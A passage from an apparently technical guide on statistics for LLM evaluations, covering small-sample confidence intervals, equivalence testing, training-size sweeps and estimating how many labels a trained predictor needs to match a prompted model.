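Most of the intervals above rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using these intervals for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. A model that answers all 20 questions of a small benchmark correctly gets an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is known exactly. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap was also unreliable for small test sets.

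They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval shifts the estimate towards 50%, much as if the model had answered four extra questions and got two right. A Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval always reaches its stated coverage but is wider than necessary.

Their main simulations draw the true accuracy from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so good coverage is expected there. With other distributions, its coverage generally stayed at or above that of the CLT. However, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that the Bayesian method for paired comparisons deteriorates beyond about 125 items, probably because it draws candidate values at random before looking at the data, and few of them fit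 a larger dataset. Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap below 100 items, and his software reports no statistics below 15.

Wang regards the CLT as adequate above about 100 questions, and Indeed found no real difference between a normal approximation and the bootstrap at 100 to 400 inputs. But Indeed simulated an accuracy of 70%, and the approximation is weakest near 0% and 100%. For an accuracy of 81% on 500 items, the CLT interval is 77.6% to 84.4% and the Wilson interval is 77.3% to 84.2%, so the choice hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the CLT works for thousands of items, but they argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse at that size, so a team need not guess how many items the CLT requires.

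If only 30 of the 500 test items belong to some class, the model's recall on that class (the share of its items that the model finds) depends on just those 30. For a recall of 0.88, Anglin calculates a CLT interval of 0.76 to 1.00 and a Wilson interval of 0.72 to 0.96. Macro-F1 gives such a class as much weight as the largest one. For F1 scores, Anglin suggests adding a few invented answers of each kind (true and false positives and negatives) before the bootstrap to keep it from behaving erratically. None of these methods helps with the other small sample in the example, the five training runs.

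### Overlapping bars and claims of equivalence

Error bars can overlap even when the gap between two methods is significant, so the overlap check that readers often use can mislead. In the example, the run-only 95% intervals overlap (80.8 to 85.6 for the classifier and 80.3 to 80.9 for the prompted model), but the run-only interval for the gap excludes zero. Checking for overlap compares the gap with the sum of the two half-widths, whereas the correct calculation combines the SEs as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller than their sum. For two methods with equal SEs and large samples, the gap is significant once it reaches 2.8 SEs, but the bars overlap until it reaches 3.9.

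The check can also fail in the other direction. Bars of one SE run from 82.3 to 84.1 and from 80.5 to 80.7, with a clear space between them, and yet the interval for new items includes zero. Bars for separate methods also leave out the pairing of items. If a paper gives each method's SE over the items, a reader can calculate

SE of gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

only if it also gives the correlation between the methods' item scores, which is why Miller asks authors to report it.

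The interval of −1.5 to 6.7 includes zero, so the team found no significant difference on new items. The two methods may still differ, because the data are also compatible with a six-point lead for the classifier. Small studies rarely find significant differences, even when one method is better.

To claim equivalence, a team first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. It then checks whether a 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% and not 95% because the team is running two tests, one against each end of the margin, each at the 5% level. In the example, the 90% interval is −0.8 to 6.0, so the team can't claim equivalence with a margin of 3 points. Increasing the data to ten runs of each method and 3,000 items would give it slightly more than an 80% chance of meeting that margin if the true gap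 were zero and the SDs stayed the same.

A margin chosen after seeing the interval proves nothing, because a wide enough margin always contains the interval. Kaplan compared his results with a margin of 5 points and acknowledges that he had not fixed it before the measurements. He also reports the smallest margin that each result would satisfy, so readers can apply their own standard. For the invented team, that margin is 6.0 points.

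Often only one end of the interval matters. Suppose the team would switch to the prompted model, which needs no training labels, as long as it scores no more than 3 points below the classifier. The upper end of the 90% interval would then have to be below 3, but it is 6.0. If the team instead wanted to be sure that the classifier is at most 1 point worse than the prompted model, and had fixed that margin in advance, the lower end of −0.8 would be enough because it is above −1.

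With a large test set, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Hagmann and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning a model that summarises news. The best runs scored 44.41 and 44.09 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The 0.32-point difference was significant (p < 0.0001), but a team that had set an equivalence margin of half a point could still call the two models equivalent.

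## Designing the training-size sweep

Each gap computed so far applies to a single training size. In a training-size sweep, the team trains the same predictor on several amounts of data, with repeated runs at each, to see where the predictor's learning curve crosses the prompted model's score. The sweep therefore needs good measurements on both sides of the crossing. In the invented review example, suppose the team now has a pool of 3,200 labelled reviews to draw from, separate from its 1,000 test reviews.

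### Choosing the sizes

The sizes should grow by a constant factor, usually two: 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Learning curves often roughly follow a power law,

error = c + a / n^b,

where c is the error that remains however much data the team adds. If b is 0.5, every doubling removes 29% of the error above c, whereas going from 1,500 to 1,600 examples removes 3% of it. Evenly spaced sizes, such as 200, 400, 600 and so on up to 1,600, would crowd onto the flat part of the curve and miss everything below 200. The small sizes also cost little. One run at each of the six smaller sizes uses 1,575 training examples in total, fewer than a single run at 1,600.

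The smallest training size has to be small enough for the trained predictor to lose to the prompted model. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, compared two small prompted models with the fitted learning curves of six kinds of classical model on 18 tables of business data. Each prompted model was scored with the prompt setup that did best on the test data, which favours prompting. Even so, in 40% of the 70 usable pairings of a table and a classical model, the classical model was already ahead at the smallest size. In those cases the sweep shows only that the crossover, where the classical model overtakes the prompted one, lies at or below the smallest size tested. When the crossover fell within the measured range, its median was about 6% of the full training set, or 60 rows out of 1,000.

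How small the first training size in a sweep must be depends on the predictor, because some predictors overtake the prompted model with fewer rows than others. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied Laya, a model that reads a text and a question with fixed options and gives each option a probability. They trained it on 143 to 2,818 rows that a language model had written and labelled, and tested it on 1,065 items. Laya with its weights unchanged serves as the prompted model here, and it scored 69.4%. Fine-tuned on 143 rows, Laya scored 74.3%, so it overtakes the prompted model somewhere below the smallest size in the sweep. A logistic regression on word and character counts scored 61.8% with 281 rows and 71.3% with 564, so it overtakes the prompted model between those sizes.

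A short pilot with one or two runs per size will show whether the range is right. If the predictor beats the prompted model at 25 labels, the team should add runs at 12 and 6. At these sizes some classes may have no examples, and a classifier can't predict a class it has never seen. The curve should include this effect because it is part of training on so few labels.

### One test set for every size

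The trained predictor at every training size and the prompted model should all be scored on the same test items. Differences between sizes are then paired comparisons, and the prompted model's score stays the same across sizes unless its answers vary between runs.

*TransMode-LLM* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows the problem with changing the test set between sample sizes. Zhang and Xu predicted how people travel (by car, on foot and so on) from survey data, with "sample sizes" of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, and all methods shared a test set only within each size. GPT-4o, with no examples in its prompt, scored 40.0%, 47.5%, 44.0% and 45.0%. It used no training data, so its score should not depend on the sample size. At sample size 100, every language-model score is a multiple of 5 points, which suggests that the test set had only 20 items. An accuracy of 45% on 20 items has an SE of 11 points, which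 is large enough to explain these differences. With 20 items, the paper's largest gain from worked examples, "42.9%" for o3-mini, would be a rise from 7 correct answers to 10. That gain is also the best result from trying five different numbers of examples, apparently chosen by test score.

The shared test set also has to be large enough to detect changes from one training size to the next. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) sorted one person's emails by type and set aside 135 of them as the test set before training anything. One hypothesis, also fixed in advance, was that a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters would beat a logistic regression by at least 3 points at every size from 300 labels up. The model led by 2.6 points with 400 labels and by 3.3 with all 587, so the hypothesis failed. But each test email counts for 0.74 points, so the two leads differ by about one email,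 and the 95% interval for the logistic regression alone is 15 points wide.

### Nested subsets or fresh draws

With nested subsets, each training set contains all the smaller ones, so the 50 labels at one size include the 25 from the size below. Each step of the curve then measures the effect of adding labels to the same set, which makes the curve smoother. Suppose the random effect of the training draw behaves like the error of an average, with variance V/n at training size n. The difference between separate draws of 200 and 400 labels then has variance V/200 + V/400 = 3V/400. If the 400 include the 200, the variance is V/200 − V/400 = V/400, a third as much.

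The disadvantage of nesting is that neighbouring points share sampling error. If the first 25 labels are unrepresentative, they still make up half of the first 50 and a quarter of the first 100. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) observes that people drawing learning curves often grow the training data only once. A single nested sequence gives no way to separate the effect of the particular sample from the method's behaviour.

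Lucca's results show how sharing data across models can mislead. Between 400 labels and all 587, accuracy on email type fell from 78.5% to 74.1% for a small fine-tuned model, from 77.8% to 76.7% for the larger one, and from 75.2% to 73.3% for the logistic regression. Lucca describes the small model's curve as falling rather than leveling off. The three drops are not independent evidence of a decline, because the models trained on the same rows and were tested on the same 135 emails. The largest drop is six emails. On the three yes-or-no questions in the same study, the average accuracy of all three models rose over the same step, so the drop on email type is more likely due to chance than to the added training data.

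Drawing a new subset at every size gives independent points and a spread that reflects the choice of training data, but it makes the curve rougher. A team can get most of the advantages of both fresh draws and nesting by nesting the subsets within a run and redrawing them between runs. In each run it shuffles the whole pool with a new seed and trains on the first 25 reviews, the first 50, the first 100 and so on. The SD at each size then includes the variation from which reviews were drawn, and each run's curve is smoother because each subset contains the previous one. In any later analysis, each run's whole curve is one independent unit, so a bootstrap has to resample curves rather than single points.

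Many sweeps also stratify, so that each subset has the same class proportions as the pool. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, notes that this reduces the variance of the curve. Stratifying makes sense if the team would collect its labels that way, but a team can't stratify examples before it knows their labels. If it would label the first 50 reviews to arrive, a stratified curve has too little spread at small sizes and is probably a little too high.

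### Why the spread vanishes near the full pool

Samples from a fixed pool of N examples overlap, like the samples of 500 from a pool of 600 mentioned earlier, and the overlap grows with their size. *Learning 3D biophysical cell properties from 2D images and cell-population statistics* (2026) gives the formula for a simple average of m items drawn without replacement:

variance = (σ²/m) × (N − m)/(N − 1).

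The first factor is the variance for independent draws. The second falls to zero as the subset approaches the pool.

| Subset as a share of the pool | SD, compared with independent draws |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 0% |

A classifier's score is not a simple average, so it follows the table only loosely, but the last row is exact for any method without randomness in training. In Khan and Misri's study, the logistic regression had an SD of 0.9 points over five runs with 75% of the rows, and 0.0 with all of them. The SD fell to 0.0 because all five full-size runs trained on the same 2,818 rows. A different set of 2,818 rows would have given a different classifier. The fine-tuned Laya varied by only 0.1 points over four full-pool seeds, although any two of those models gave different answers on 9.5% of the test items. Khan and Misri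 call this the quietest case, but they use that SD to judge other differences at the full size because they have nothing better.

The simplest way to limit overlap between training subsets is to stop the sweep at half the pool, so the hypothetical sweep ends at 1,600 of 3,200 reviews. Even there, the SD is probably about 30% too small. Dividing it by √(1 − m/N), where m is the subset size and N is the pool size, gives a rough correction. The team can also split the pool into non-overlapping subsets, either two of 1,600 reviews, four of 800 or eight of 400. If it includes a point at the full pool, it should plot that point without an error bar, or with one labelled as showing only variation in training.

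### Tuning and training length at each size

The best hyperparameters change with the amount of data. A logistic regression, for example, usually needs a stronger penalty on large weights with 50 labels than with 1,600. *The Shape of Learning Curves* therefore recommends that the learner tune itself by cross-validation on each training set it receives, because using the same hyperparameters at every size gives a worse curve than the method can achieve. If the team tuned on the full pool, the results at small sizes also depend on labels that a team with only 50 would not have.

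A comparison with a prompted model is meant to show what a team could achieve with n labels, and a team with 50 labels can choose hyperparameters that suit 50 labels. Fixed hyperparameters tend to make the trained predictor look worse at sizes they fit badly, which moves the crossover. Neither Lucca nor Khan and Misri retuned by size. Lucca argues that with one set of hyperparameters the curve measures data and not tuning, which is reasonable for studying one fixed recipe.

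Validation labels count towards n. Lucca took 10% of each budget for validation, so the run with 50 labels trained on about 45 emails and used about 5 to decide when to stop. Five emails are too few for choosing between settings. Cross-validation uses the labels better because every example is used for both training and validation. At the smallest sizes, the team should compare only a handful of settings or use defaults fixed in advance.

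For models trained in many small updates, a training-size sweep can also change the length of training. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so a fixed number of epochs means fewer updates on less data. Khan and Misri used four epochs throughout, which gave 12 updates with 143 rows and 160 with 2,818, so part of the rise in their curve could come from longer training. To check, they retrained on 143 rows for 54 epochs and on 564 rows for 20, about 160 updates each. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points in both cases, closing 15% and 23% of the distance to the full-pool score. Neither gain was significant, and a second four-epoch run on 564 rows scored higher than the 20-epoch run. The extra epochs also made the stated probabilities much less reliable. With 143 rows, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew from 6.7% to 20.6%.

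Training for a fixed number of epochs can undertrain the model at small sizes, and training for a fixed number of updates can repeat a few examples until the model overfits. Using validation to choose the training length at each size, with a generous limit, avoids both problems. Lucca used early stopping but allowed at most three epochs. With 50 labels, one of his two runs of the small model did best in the third epoch, so it might have improved with more training. The two runs averaged 49.3%, worse than the same model without any training (52.6%).

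### More runs where the spread is larger

Scores vary more when the training set is small. If the SD falls as 1/√n, the invented classifier's SD of 1.6 points at 500 labels becomes 3.2 points at 125. An SE of 0.7 then takes 5 runs at 500 labels or 20 runs at 125, a total of 2,500 training examples in each case. Equal precision therefore takes about the same number of training examples at every size, so there is little reason to do fewer runs at the small sizes.

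Published sweeps often do the opposite. This is Khan and Misri's, with accuracies and SDs in percent or points:

| Rows | Runs of Laya | Fine-tuned Laya | Gain from the previous size | Logistic regression, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 1 | 74.3 | | 52.6 ± 1.2 |
| 281 | 1 | 74.6 | +0.4 | 61.8 ± 0.8 |
| 564 | 2 | 79.8 ± 1.6 | +5.2 | 71.3 ± 0.6 |
| 987 | 1 | 82.7 | +2.9 | 77.8 ± 0.8 |
| 1,413 | 2 | 84.8 ± 0.7 | +2.1 | 81.8 ± 0.9 |
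| 2,108 | 1 | 87.0 | +2.2 | 85.0 ± 0.9 |
| 2,818 | 4 | 86.9 ± 0.1 | −0.2 | 85.9 ± 0.0 |

Reporting the gain from each increase in training size alongside the SD between seeds is good practice, but few papers do it. Khan and Misri also call a gain "within seed noise" if it is less than twice the SD at the smaller size. By this rule, the gain from 564 to 987 rows (2.9 points, SD 1.6) is within seed noise, and the gain from 1,413 to 2,108 rows (2.2 points, SD 0.7) is not. They do not classify gains measured from a size with only one run.

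Each SD comes from only two runs, too few to estimate it reliably. If the two SDs had been the other way round, which is entirely possible, both verdicts would have flipped. The threshold is also a little lenient. The difference between a single run and the mean of two runs has an SE of 1.2 SDs, so twice the SD is only 1.6 SEs. Even if the SD were known exactly, about one in ten steps between equally good sizes would pass the rule. The extra rows may still have helped where a step is "within seed noise", since accuracy rose by 7 points between 564 and 2,818 rows. Comparing sizes further apart, or fitting one curve to all the points, uses the data better.

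Each run means training a whole network, so there are few runs at each training size. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) therefore estimates a single variance parameter from all the sizes together, but still gives each size its own variance when weighting the points. A team can do the same if it assumes that the SD changes smoothly with n.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (May 2026) reports a training-size sweep with no information on spread. Its trained predictor is a logistic regression that predicts from a question whether a small language model will answer it well enough, so that a router can send the harder questions to a larger model. The table gives AUROCs for the Qwen model discussed earlier and for the other two models, Llama and Mistral.

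| Small model | Label-free method | 25 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels | 250 labels | 500 labels | About 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.714 | 0.757 | 0.511 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.620 |
| Llama | 0.650 | 0.624 | 0.470 | 0.692 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.646 |
| Mistral | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.566 | 0.650 | 0.649 |

With 25 labels, the predictor's score ranges from 0.48 for Mistral to 0.76 for Qwen, and each curve changes direction at least twice. The paper gives one value per cell and does not state how many training sets it used for each, so the safest assumption is one. Its bootstrap intervals resample test questions but not training sets. This omission may matter, because the same kind of classifier trained on 1,000 examples scores 0.664 for Qwen in the main results but 0.620 in the sweep, and the paper does not explain the difference. The label-free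 method's significant lead on Qwen is 0.049, about as large as that difference.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* concludes that the trained predictor converges at around 250 labels and never exceeds the label-free method. But for Mistral the predictor's score rises by 8 points between 250 and 500 labels, and for Llama the predictor is ahead of the label-free method at 100 and 250. The broader conclusion, that 1,000 labels bring no clear advantage here, may well be right, but the curves aren't enough to establish where the predictor levels off or whether it overtakes the label-free method. Twenty training draws per size would have helped, and with a logistic regression they would have taken only seconds to compute.

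### Letting the prompted model use the labels

A flat line for the prompted model helps a team with no labels decide whether to collect some. A team that already has n labels wants to know how best to use them, and one option is to give them to the prompted model. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned small language models to extract relations between entities from text. On general-domain text, their best model with under a billion parameters averaged an F1 of 0.83, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two large models received no labelled examples, so the gap combines the benefit of having labels with the benefit of fine-tuning on them. Christou and Tsoumakas state that the result holds for this protocol and does not mean small models are intrinsically stronger.

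In every run, the team gives both methods the same draw of n labels, so that the prompted model has its own curve. When n is small, all the labelled reviews can go into the prompt as worked examples. When n is larger, the team can turn every labelled review into a vector, retrieve the 20 or so most similar to each test review, and put only those in the prompt. More labels then give closer matches without lengthening the prompt. The team tunes the number of retrieved examples within the budget, and can use each labelled review as a validation item if the search skips that review. Because the two methods share their draws, the team can pair their runs.

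The prompted model's curve may be nearly flat. When Ding moved from no examples to five, the median error fell by 0.044 on classification tables (where error is 1 minus the AUROC) and by 0.105 on regression tables. More examples hardly helped. Thirty of the students who ran the experiments also tried 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 examples, and in 59% of the resulting curves the fitted exponent b was below 0.05, compared with about 0.5 for training. The evidence covers only small, inexpensive models, at most 20 examples and, as far as the description shows, no retrieval, so it doesn't establish Ding's claim that the prompted model's line is a ceiling.

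*OraclePhys* (Li, Song et al., 2026) included a control of this kind with a much stronger prompted model. The model reads a description of a steel building frame and predicts which storey deforms most under a sideways load, and a physics simulation supplies the right answer. On 150 of the harder frames, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 50% of the time without examples and 43% with 32 worked examples. With the examples, it got 9 frames right that it had missed without them, but missed 19 that it had got right, a difference that is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.087). A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 73%.

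The control rules out the objection that the large model only needed to see a few answers. It is weaker evidence about how the two models compare when given the same number of labels, since the fine-tuned model had learned from about 4,000 labelled frames and the prompt contained 32. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model with one number of examples, and that many more examples might help. A sweep would add the fine-tuned model's score with 32 labels and the prompted model's score with retrieval from all 4,000.

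### Signs of a faulty sweep

A curve that is flat from its first point usually means that the sweep began too high. If Khan and Misri had started at 2,108 rows, they would have measured 87.0% and 86.9%, and a reader could have concluded that the amount of data doesn't affect Laya. In a comparison, the trained predictor winning at every size is also a sign that the sweep began too high.

A kink in the curve suggests that something other than n changed at that point. In *OraclePhys*, the last doubling of the original data added only 2 points on the harder frames, while a second round of training on harder examples added 9, as much as three doublings. Li and colleagues correctly attribute this to the kind of data, but on a plot against the number of examples alone, the curve would appear to steepen. A kink can also arise unintentionally when a pool's first thousand labels come from experts and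 the rest from a cheaper source. Code can also change during a sweep. Khan and Misri's four full-pool runs came from earlier work that stored the model's weights differently, although they used the same trainer and evaluation code.

Readers can learn very little from the shape of a curve with one seed per point. A jagged curve like the router study's at least indicates that the spread is large, but a curve from a single nested sequence can look smooth and still be several points off at the small sizes. Counting the fitted models behind the points is quicker than judging the shape. Khan and Misri's curve for Laya has seven points and twelve fitted models, and four of the points come from a single run each.

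## Estimating how many labels match the prompted model

The trained predictor's learning curve reaches the prompted model's flat line at the equivalent sample size, n*. Gao and colleagues define it as

n* = the smallest n for which e(n) ≤ e,

where e(n) is the trained predictor's expected error with n labels and e is the prompted model's error. If no amount of data is enough, n* is infinite. If n* is 1, a predictor trained on a single example already does as well as the prompted model.

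A poorly chosen predictor needs more labels to match the prompted model, so the prompted model looks more valuable than it is. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend predictors that suit the task. A careless prompt has the opposite effect, because it raises e and lowers n*.

### Training on separate blocks

Estimating e(n) requires many training sets of size n and many test items. Gao and colleagues get both from one labelled dataset. They shuffle it, cut it into blocks of n examples, train one model on each block, and test that model on everything outside its block. With 3,200 labelled reviews and n = 100, this gives 32 classifiers, each scored on the other 3,100 reviews. Ordinary cross-validation instead trains on most of the data and tests on a small part.

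Separate blocks avoid the overlap problem, and the number of runs adjusts itself, from 128 classifiers at n = 25 to two at n = 1,600. The variance of the estimated error is approximately

Var = (V_train + 2C)/B + V_test/N,

where B is the number of blocks and N the size of the whole dataset. V_train is the variance between training sets and V_test the variance between items. C is a covariance, which arises because every example helps to train one model and then tests all the others. Gao and colleagues apply the same formula to the item-by-item differences between the two methods' errors, so the comparison with the prompted model is paired.

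With only a few blocks, V_train is hard to estimate. Above 400 labels, they switch to a formula that leaves it out, assuming that large training sets all produce nearly the same model. They chose this threshold by simulation. The assumption is reasonable for the two methods they use, the lasso (a linear model with a penalty that sets many weights to zero) and random forests. It would be risky for fine-tuned language models, whose scores can differ by several points between runs.

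### Testing one size at a time

The obvious estimate of n* is the smallest training size at which the trained predictor's measured performance reaches the prompted model's. Noise tends to make this estimate too small, because one lucky result is enough to meet the criterion. In the router study from the previous section, this rule would put n* for Qwen at 25 labels, although the trained predictor lost at every larger size.

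Gao and colleagues instead run a sequence of tests, starting at the smallest training size. The null hypothesis at each size is that the trained predictor is at least as good as the prompted model. If the prompted model is significantly better, they reject the hypothesis and move to the next size. They stop at the first size where they cannot reject it. In an invented example, the prompted model's error is 18.0% and the gap between the two models' errors has an SE of 1.2 points at every size.

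| Labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor's error (%) | 26.0 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Gap in points | −8.0 | −3.3 | 0.0 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the prompted model leads by more than 1.64 SEs, or 2.0 points. It rejects at 25 and 50 labels but not at 100, so the team can state with 95% confidence that n* is at least 51.

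This procedure needs no correction for multiple testing, even though it can run many tests at the 5% level. Below n* every null hypothesis is false, so rejecting it is correct. The bound can be too high only if the team rejects at the first size where the trained predictor really is as good as the prompted model, and that is a single test with a 5% error rate. Later tests don't add to this rate because they happen only after the team has made that mistake.

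The proof assumes that the expected error never rises as n grows, but real curves sometimes do rise. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* reports scores on two tasks that dipped at 1,000 labels, where the training schedule switched from 20 epochs to 5. The lower bound still holds for the tested sizes, because the null hypothesis is false at every tested size before the first crossing. But an irregular curve could cross the line at an untested size, or cross back later, and then the claim that training wins from n* onwards would be wrong.

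Gao and colleagues give only a lower bound on n*. Reversing their reasoning gives an upper bound. We start at the largest training size and move down for as long as the trained predictor is significantly ahead. In the example, it is ahead by more than 2.0 points at 400 and 200 labels but not at 100, so n* is at most 200. Together, the two bounds form a 90% interval from 51 to 200.

### What a prompted model is worth on a household survey

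Gao and colleagues applied their method to the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of US households. They turned each respondent's characteristics into a short persona, asked ChatGPT-4 to predict one of the person's other answers, and compared the results with those of predictors trained on the survey data.

| Outcome | ChatGPT-4's error | Lower bound on n*, lasso | Lower bound on n*, random forest |
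|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (root mean squared) | 20 | 17 |
| Home ownership | 24% | 676 | 590 |
| Drinking | 40% | 59 | 41 |
| Smoking | 23% | 1 | 1 |

They summarise this as about 20 observations for wages and about 600 for home ownership. Those figures are lower bounds, so the true n* for home ownership could be 700 or several thousand. They conclude that the model has essentially no predictive value for smoking, but a lower bound of 1 does not rule out any value of n*. The model's 23% error rate is better evidence for their conclusion, because about one American adult in nine smoked cigarettes in 2021, so answering "no" for everyone would probably have been wrong less often.

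All four outcomes describe the same people, yet the bounds differ by a factor of several hundred. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) reports the same pattern on 316 tasks from 31 tables. Only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC lay between tables, and the rest lay between outcomes within a table. Some outcomes are harder to predict for trained models too. When Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of a trained gradient-boosting model, the share between tables rose to 53%. About half the variation was still within tables, so a team can't assume that n* measured for one survey question applies to the next.

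### Solving for n* with a fitted curve

A team can also fit the power law from the previous section, error(n) = a/n^b + c, to all the points of the sweep. Setting the fitted error equal to the prompted model's error e and solving for n gives

n* = (a / (e − c))^(1/b).

The errors in the invented table lie on the curve with a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 0.10. For e = 0.18, a/(e − c) is 0.8/0.08 = 10, and squaring it gives n* = 100. Better prompted models have much larger values of n*:

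| Prompted model's error | n* | n* if the error is 1 point higher | n* if the error is 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 100 | 79 | 131 |
| 0.15 | 256 | 178 | 400 |
| 0.12 | 1,600 | 711 | 6,400 |

A one-point mistake in e has little effect on n* in the first row and a very large effect in the last, because the curve flattens as labels are added. Near 100 labels, one more label lowers the error by about 0.04 points, so a one-point mistake shifts n* by about 25 labels. Near 1,600 labels, a hundred more labels lower the error by only 0.06 points. For small mistakes, the relative change in n* is the change in e divided by b × (e − c), and e − c is small wherever the curve is nearly flat.

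With 1,000 test items, an error of 0.12 has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point and a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.14. At 0.14, n* is 400. At 0.10, the prompted model's error equals the floor of the curve, so n* is infinite. "At least 400" is therefore a fair way to report the result, while "n* = 1,600" is misleading. For an error of 0.18, the same calculation gives a usable range for n* of about 60 to 200.

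These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the curve. Raising c by one point has the same effect as lowering e by one point, and c is often the worst-measured parameter because it describes sizes beyond the sweep. Pairing recovers some precision. The two-way bootstrap can account for all this if the team refits the curve and solves for n* in every resample. When a resample has no solution, its n* counts as infinite, because dropping it would make the upper end of the range too low.

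### A benchmark with 126 replicators

Ding used this formula on the 18 business tables described in the previous section, with an unusual amount of replication. On a graduate course, 126 students each evaluated three of the tables, using the same starter notebook and the same test rows. They ran each table with eight setups, which combined two models (GPT-4.1 nano and mini), two ways of writing a table row as text, and either no worked examples or five. Between 16 and 29 students ran every combination of table and setup. A companion study by 127 students supplied the classical models' learning curves. Against the best prompt setup for each table, the 70 usable pairings (out of 80) divide as follows:

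| Where the trained model overtakes the prompted one | Pairings |
|---|---|
| At or below the smallest training size | 28 |
| Within the measured range | 32 |
| Beyond the full training set | 4 |
| Never | 6 |

Trained predictors therefore beat the prompted model within the available labels in 86% of pairings (95% interval 76% to 94%). For gradient boosting and random forests, the figure was 94%. The median crossover of 5.9% of the training set covers only the 32 pairings in the second row, and its interval is 0.5% to 17%. A percentage is also a poor unit for n*, because n* does not depend on how many rows were published. The tables have between 303 and 53,940 rows, so 5.9% of the training set is about 14 labels for the smallest and 2,500 for the largest.

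In the replication, the measured errors depended on who ran the comparison, even though all the students followed nominally the same protocol. Ding calculated the coefficient of variation (the SD divided by the mean) of the students' errors for each of the 144 combinations of table and setup, and the median was 0.148. On the invented curve, an error of 0.18 with that much spread has an SD of 2.7 percentage points, and raising or lowering the error by one SD changes n* from 100 to 56 or 225.

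The overall conclusion varied less. Crossovers estimated from the pooled curves and from the students' own curves typically differed by a factor of 1.3, and the two analyses nearly always agreed on whether the trained model was ahead from the start. But this check compares pooled results with each other, so a single team should expect larger differences. Ding therefore recommends reporting the decision as a range.

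The benchmark has three main limits, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. The first is that it used smaller models. In a voluntary extension with 11 students, the larger GPT-4.1 did better in 85% to 90% of comparisons, so trained predictors would need more labels to match stronger models.

Another is that the students asked for a yes or no answer, and Ding calculated AUROC from those hard labels. Asking for a probability instead raised AUROC by a median of 0.04 on ten tables. Ding expects this change to move the crossover only modestly. That is true where the learning curve is steep, but on the invented curve, lowering the error from 0.18 to 0.14 quadruples n*.

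The test sets had at most 100 rows, which gives a single AUROC an SD of about 0.05 and makes n* for any one table very uncertain. The small test sets probably did not bias the overall result, because when Ding rescored the best setups on up to 2,500 rows, training won in 94% of pairings.

### Contamination

If a language model saw the test labels during pretraining, its measured error is too low and n* is too high. On the invented curve, a model with a true error of 0.15 and a measured error of 0.13 would appear to match a predictor trained on 711 labels, when it really matches one trained on 256.

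Ding's tables are standard public datasets, so they were almost certainly in the models' training data. Ding rated how widely each table appears in tutorials and found no significant correlation between that rating and the models' errors (−0.13, p = 0.60). He also altered the prompts for six tables. Hiding the column names or the nature of the task had small, inconsistent effects. Replacing every number with its decile, a rank from 0 to 9, moved the language models' performance towards chance on the tables where they had previously done better than chance. A logistic regression trained on the same deciles lost at most 0.09 in AUROC.

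Ding rightly does not claim that this proves memorisation. A model that had memorised the rows would need exact values to recognise them, but a model with real medical knowledge would also do worse without them, because medical knowledge applies more readily to a blood sugar of 180 than to a rank of 7.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) ran a more decisive test in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They removed every row of one class from the examples in the prompt and then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label the removed rows. A predictor that learns only from the prompt can't give a label that isn't there, and all eight classical methods scored zero. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two famous datasets, breast cancer and iris, and to a large extent on two others, so it must have had another source for those labels. After this check and a second filter,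 Garnelo and Czarnecki kept 11 of their 19 datasets.

Data released after a model's training cutoff avoid the problem. The survey answers that Gao and colleagues used came out 18 months after ChatGPT-4's documented cutoff. Comparing a model's scores on old and new datasets to detect leaked labels requires a trained model as a control, because the new datasets may be harder. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, every language model's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.08 lower on the newer datasets, which were published after the cutoffs of all but one recent model. TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables that learned each task from labelled examples, lost about as much, so the drop was probably due to harder datasets and not leaked labels.

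### How n* changes with the task, the predictor and the unit

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) studied a model that finds names, addresses and other personal details in text. The filter is not a prompted chat model, but it needs no labels for a new task, so its score, like a prompted model's, does not change with training size. For the trained predictor, Uppala fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on four training sizes. The table gives F1 scores, with GPT-4o, prompted without examples, in the last column.

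| Text | Filter | 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | All labels | GPT-4o |
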